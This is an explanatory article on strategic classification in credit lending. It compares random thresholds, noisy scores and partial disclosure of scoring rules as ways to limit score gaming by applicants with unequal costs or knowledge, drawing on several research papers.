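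The random rule compares less favourably with a fixed threshold when the groups' costs are closer. In this example, the random rule's total error is a quarter of A's reach, while the best fixed threshold's is half the difference between the two reaches. The random rule is therefore more accurate only if B's reach is less than half of A's. If both groups had a reach of 0.20, a fixed threshold of 0.70 would produce no errors, while the random rule would still get 5 per cent of decisions wrong.

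The range of thresholds also has to be wide enough to deter the applicants who can game at the lowest cost. If some members of A had a reach of 0.40, the range would have to be twice as wide, and the total error would be 10 per cent.

### Will the lender keep its promise?

If a random rule stops gaming, the lender has a reason to abandon the rule. Once nobody games, every score is accurate, and the lender in the example could eliminate its errors by approving everyone who scores 0.50 or above. Applicants who expected this would start gaming again. Braverman and Garg proved that whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one, the lender could do better still by breaking its promise to use it.

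Competition makes the promise to randomize thresholds harder to keep and less effective. If three lenders draw their thresholds independently, someone with a 25 per cent chance at each has a 58 per cent chance of getting at least one loan. Near the bottom of the range, an extra point would raise that overall chance three times as much as it would with a single lender. Gaming would then be worthwhile again for some members of both groups, unless the lenders coordinated on a wider range of thresholds.

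Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the scores instead, for example by restricting the information a lender may use. The lender posts a fixed threshold but sees only a noisy version of each score. Gaming raises an applicant's expected score, but the noise keeps approval uncertain. If the noise is normally distributed and costs are linear, gaming stops once the noise's standard deviation is at least 0.4 times the low-cost group's reach. The lender doesn't have to promise anything, because it can't see the accurate scores.

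They analysed two groups with identical qualifications and different gaming costs. Without noise, the threshold with the best overall accuracy was less accurate for the smaller group, whether that group's costs were higher or lower, as long as the two groups' costs were not too far apart. With enough noise, nobody gamed the score, and because the groups were otherwise identical, accuracy was equal and all three fairness metrics held.

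Noise can even make the lender more accurate overall. In one example, the groups were the same size and gaming cost one of them ten times as much as the other. The formulas imply that a lender with noisy scores kept 91 per cent of the accuracy that scores add when nobody games, while a lender with exact scores kept 88 per cent. The difference affects few decisions, because the likelihood of repayment rises very slowly with the score in this example. If gaming cost one group only twice as much, noise would make the lender less accurate, with 91 per cent kept with noise and 96 per cent without.

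### Random thresholds for similar treatment

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, by Zuo and Khalili, uses random thresholds for a different purpose, which is to treat applicants with similar scores similarly. A fixed threshold can't do this. An applicant just above the effective threshold games the score, at a cost close to the full value of the loan, and is approved, while an applicant just below it doesn't game the score and is refused.

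Spreading out the threshold smooths this jump. If no value of the threshold has a probability density above L, two applicants' chances of approval can differ by at most L times the difference in their scores. To find the most accurate distribution within this limit, Zuo and Khalili divide the possible thresholds into bins of equal width and solve a linear programme:

minimise Σ E_k p_k, subject to Σ p_k × width = 1 and 0 ≤ p_k ≤ L.

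Here p_k is the density in bin k, and E_k is the error rate summed over that bin. The solution fills each bin up to the limit, starting with the most accurate, until the probabilities add up to 1. The demographic parity version gives each group its own distribution and adds a constraint that the expected approval rates match.

Applicants in this model respond to the random threshold after the lender has drawn it, so randomness doesn't deter gaming. That makes random thresholds a poor remedy for unequal gaming costs. The experiments don't test them for that purpose, since both groups face the same costs.

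On the 2003 credit scores of white and Black borrowers, the strictest limit reduced accuracy only slightly. The F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, fell from 0.986 to 0.975. The largest difference in treatment, relative to the difference in scores, fell from 4.4 to 0.1, but the gap in approval rates stayed at 0.355.

The approval gap fell only when Zuo and Khalili added the parity constraint. The tightest constraint reduced the gap to 0.050, with an F1 score of 0.756. A pair of fixed thresholds, one for each group, gave a gap of 0.115 and an F1 score of 0.857. Random thresholds with almost the same gap had an F1 score of 0.818, so here randomness made the treatment of individuals more similar but reduced accuracy.

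### Is it fair to decide by chance?

People may object to a random threshold because two applicants with the same score can get different decisions. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. A refused applicant may also find it hard to accept that someone no better qualified got the loan by luck.

One reply is that the two applicants had the same chance. Fixed thresholds also separate people who are nearly identical. At a threshold of 0.65 in the earlier example, a member of B who starts at 0.551 can get a loan but one who starts at 0.549 can't, while a member of A can get one with either score. The random rule replaces a difference based on gaming costs with one based on luck, which at least doesn't favour either group.

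This reply is weaker because the lender can't limit chance to close calls. The range of thresholds has to be as wide as the low-cost group's reach, so if gaming is easy for that group, the lender also has to leave clear cases to chance. With a reach of 0.40, the range would run from 0.30 to 0.70, and someone at 0.65 would have a one-in-eight chance of refusal despite being well above the qualification line.

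### What happens when applicants see a blurred version of the rule?

A lender could also make gaming harder by revealing less about how it calculates scores. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, studied how this affects groups with different gaming costs. In their model, the score is a weighted sum of features, such as credit utilisation and the age of a person's accounts. Applicants see each weight with a random error, and the standard deviation of that error is called the noise. There is no approval threshold, and applicants value a higher score.

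Suppose first that applicants take what they see at face value. Consider one feature with a true weight of w, and an applicant who believes the weight is w + e. If changing the feature by z costs ½az², the applicant chooses

z = (w + e) / a.

The score rises by w(w + e)/a, and the applicant's net gain, the rise in score minus its cost, is

(w² − e²) / (2a).

A mistake in either direction reduces the net gain, because the applicant either spends too much or misses a worthwhile change. Across many applicants, the mistakes cancel out in the average score but not in the average cost. Because a is in the denominator, the same mistake wastes more in the low-cost group, whose members make larger changes.

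Avasarala and colleagues plot a case with two features, weighted 1 and 0.5. The cost parameters a are 2 and 1 for the low-cost group (A) and 4 and 3 for the high-cost group (B). Their formulas give these averages.

| Noise | Rise in score, A / B | Cost, A / B | Net gain, A / B | Gap in net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.33 | 0.72 / 0.30 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0 |
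| 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.33 | 1.13 / 0.46 | −0.38 / −0.13 | −0.25 |

The gap in scores stays at 0.42 however much the lender conceals. The gap in net gain, which the paper calls the utility gap, falls to zero when the noise is about 0.67 and reverses with more noise. The groups are equal at 0.67 because both have lost most of their net gain, 91 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge that each group does best under full disclosure.

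The constant score gap also doesn't guarantee a constant gap in approval rates. Noise makes individual results vary more, especially in the low-cost group, and a lender with a threshold would approve some people and refuse others because of that noise.

### What if applicants allow for the noise?

Applicants who know that their information is unreliable should rely on it less. Avasarala and colleagues model this with Bayesian applicants, who start with a belief about each weight and adjust it towards what they see. If γ is the standard deviation of the initial belief and σ is the noise, they move a fraction

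γ² / (γ² + σ²)

of the way from their initial guess to the signal. When the noise is very large, they ignore the signal and act on the guess, so the gaps can't grow without limit.

The next table uses the same weights and costs, with γ set to 1. Each cell shows the score gap, then the gap in net gain.

| Applicants | Full disclosure | Noise of 1 | No useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the signal at face value | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.42 / −0.25 | 0.42 / falls without limit |
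| Bayesian, initial guess correct | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.42 / 0.09 | 0.42 / 0.21 |
| Bayesian, initially assume no feature matters | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 |

Secrecy removes both gaps only in the last row, where applicants make no changes if they learn nothing about the rule. If the changes that secrecy prevents are pure gaming, this is a good outcome for the lender. In the middle row, applicants already have the rule right but aren't sure of it, so secrecy has no effect and a noisy hint misleads them. The gap in net gain is then smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure, as Avasarala and colleagues find in many other cases. To choose that level, a lender would need to know what applicants already believe, how they reason and what gaming costs them.

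### When the groups know different things

When one group starts out better informed, the effect of disclosure depends on which group it is. In the same example, suppose A knows both weights and B knows only the first. With no disclosure, B's members leave the second feature alone, and the score gap is 0.50. Full disclosure reduces it to 0.42. If instead B knows both weights and A knows only the first, full disclosure raises the gap from 0.17 to 0.42. Both cases end at the same gap because disclosure removes the difference in knowledge. The gap widens in the second case because A's ignorance had been offsetting its lower costs.

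Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) explain how such differences can arise in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*. In their model, applicants never see the scoring rule and infer it from their peers' scores. If nobody in an applicant's community has had a mortgage, the applicant can't learn how mortgages affect the score. Cautious applicants change only the features they have learned about.

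This model concerns real improvement, not gaming, and the lender chooses the rule that most improves the true quality of both groups combined. That rule may differ from the one that best predicts quality. In one example with equal costs, each group knows about one feature of its own, with a true weight of ⅔, and both know about a third, with a true weight of ⅓. Scoring people by the true weights produces a total improvement of 1.11. Giving all three features a weight of 0.58 produces 1.15, because it puts more weight on the feature both groups can act on.

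Bechavod and colleagues also proved that the best rule for the two groups combined can lower one group's true quality. Suppose a practice has no direct effect on repayment, but makes saving easier in one group and harder in the other. A rule that rewards the practice may help the first group enough to raise the total, while members of the second group follow the incentive and become less able to repay. This can't happen if the groups have similar costs, or if they have very little information in common.

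One analysis shows that the difference in improvement between groups is limited by how differently the groups understand the rule. Avasarala and colleagues derive a similar limit for Bayesian applicants with equal costs, and it shrinks to zero under full disclosure. Full disclosure therefore reliably remedies disparities caused by unequal knowledge, but not those caused by unequal costs.

A lender could also disclose a list of fairness constraints without saying which one it uses. Lv and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups under this policy than under full disclosure, but their evidence is weak. Their applicants all face the same gaming costs, and the gap in approval rates grows as applicants gradually work out which constraint applies. In the slowest-learning case, it rises from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty.

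Hidden scoring rules are also likely to leak, as the case of the Kenyan borrower with 30 SIM cards suggests. People with the money and contacts to test a hidden rule would learn it first. If they belong mostly to the low-cost group, secrecy would add to the advantage that group already has from its lower gaming costs.
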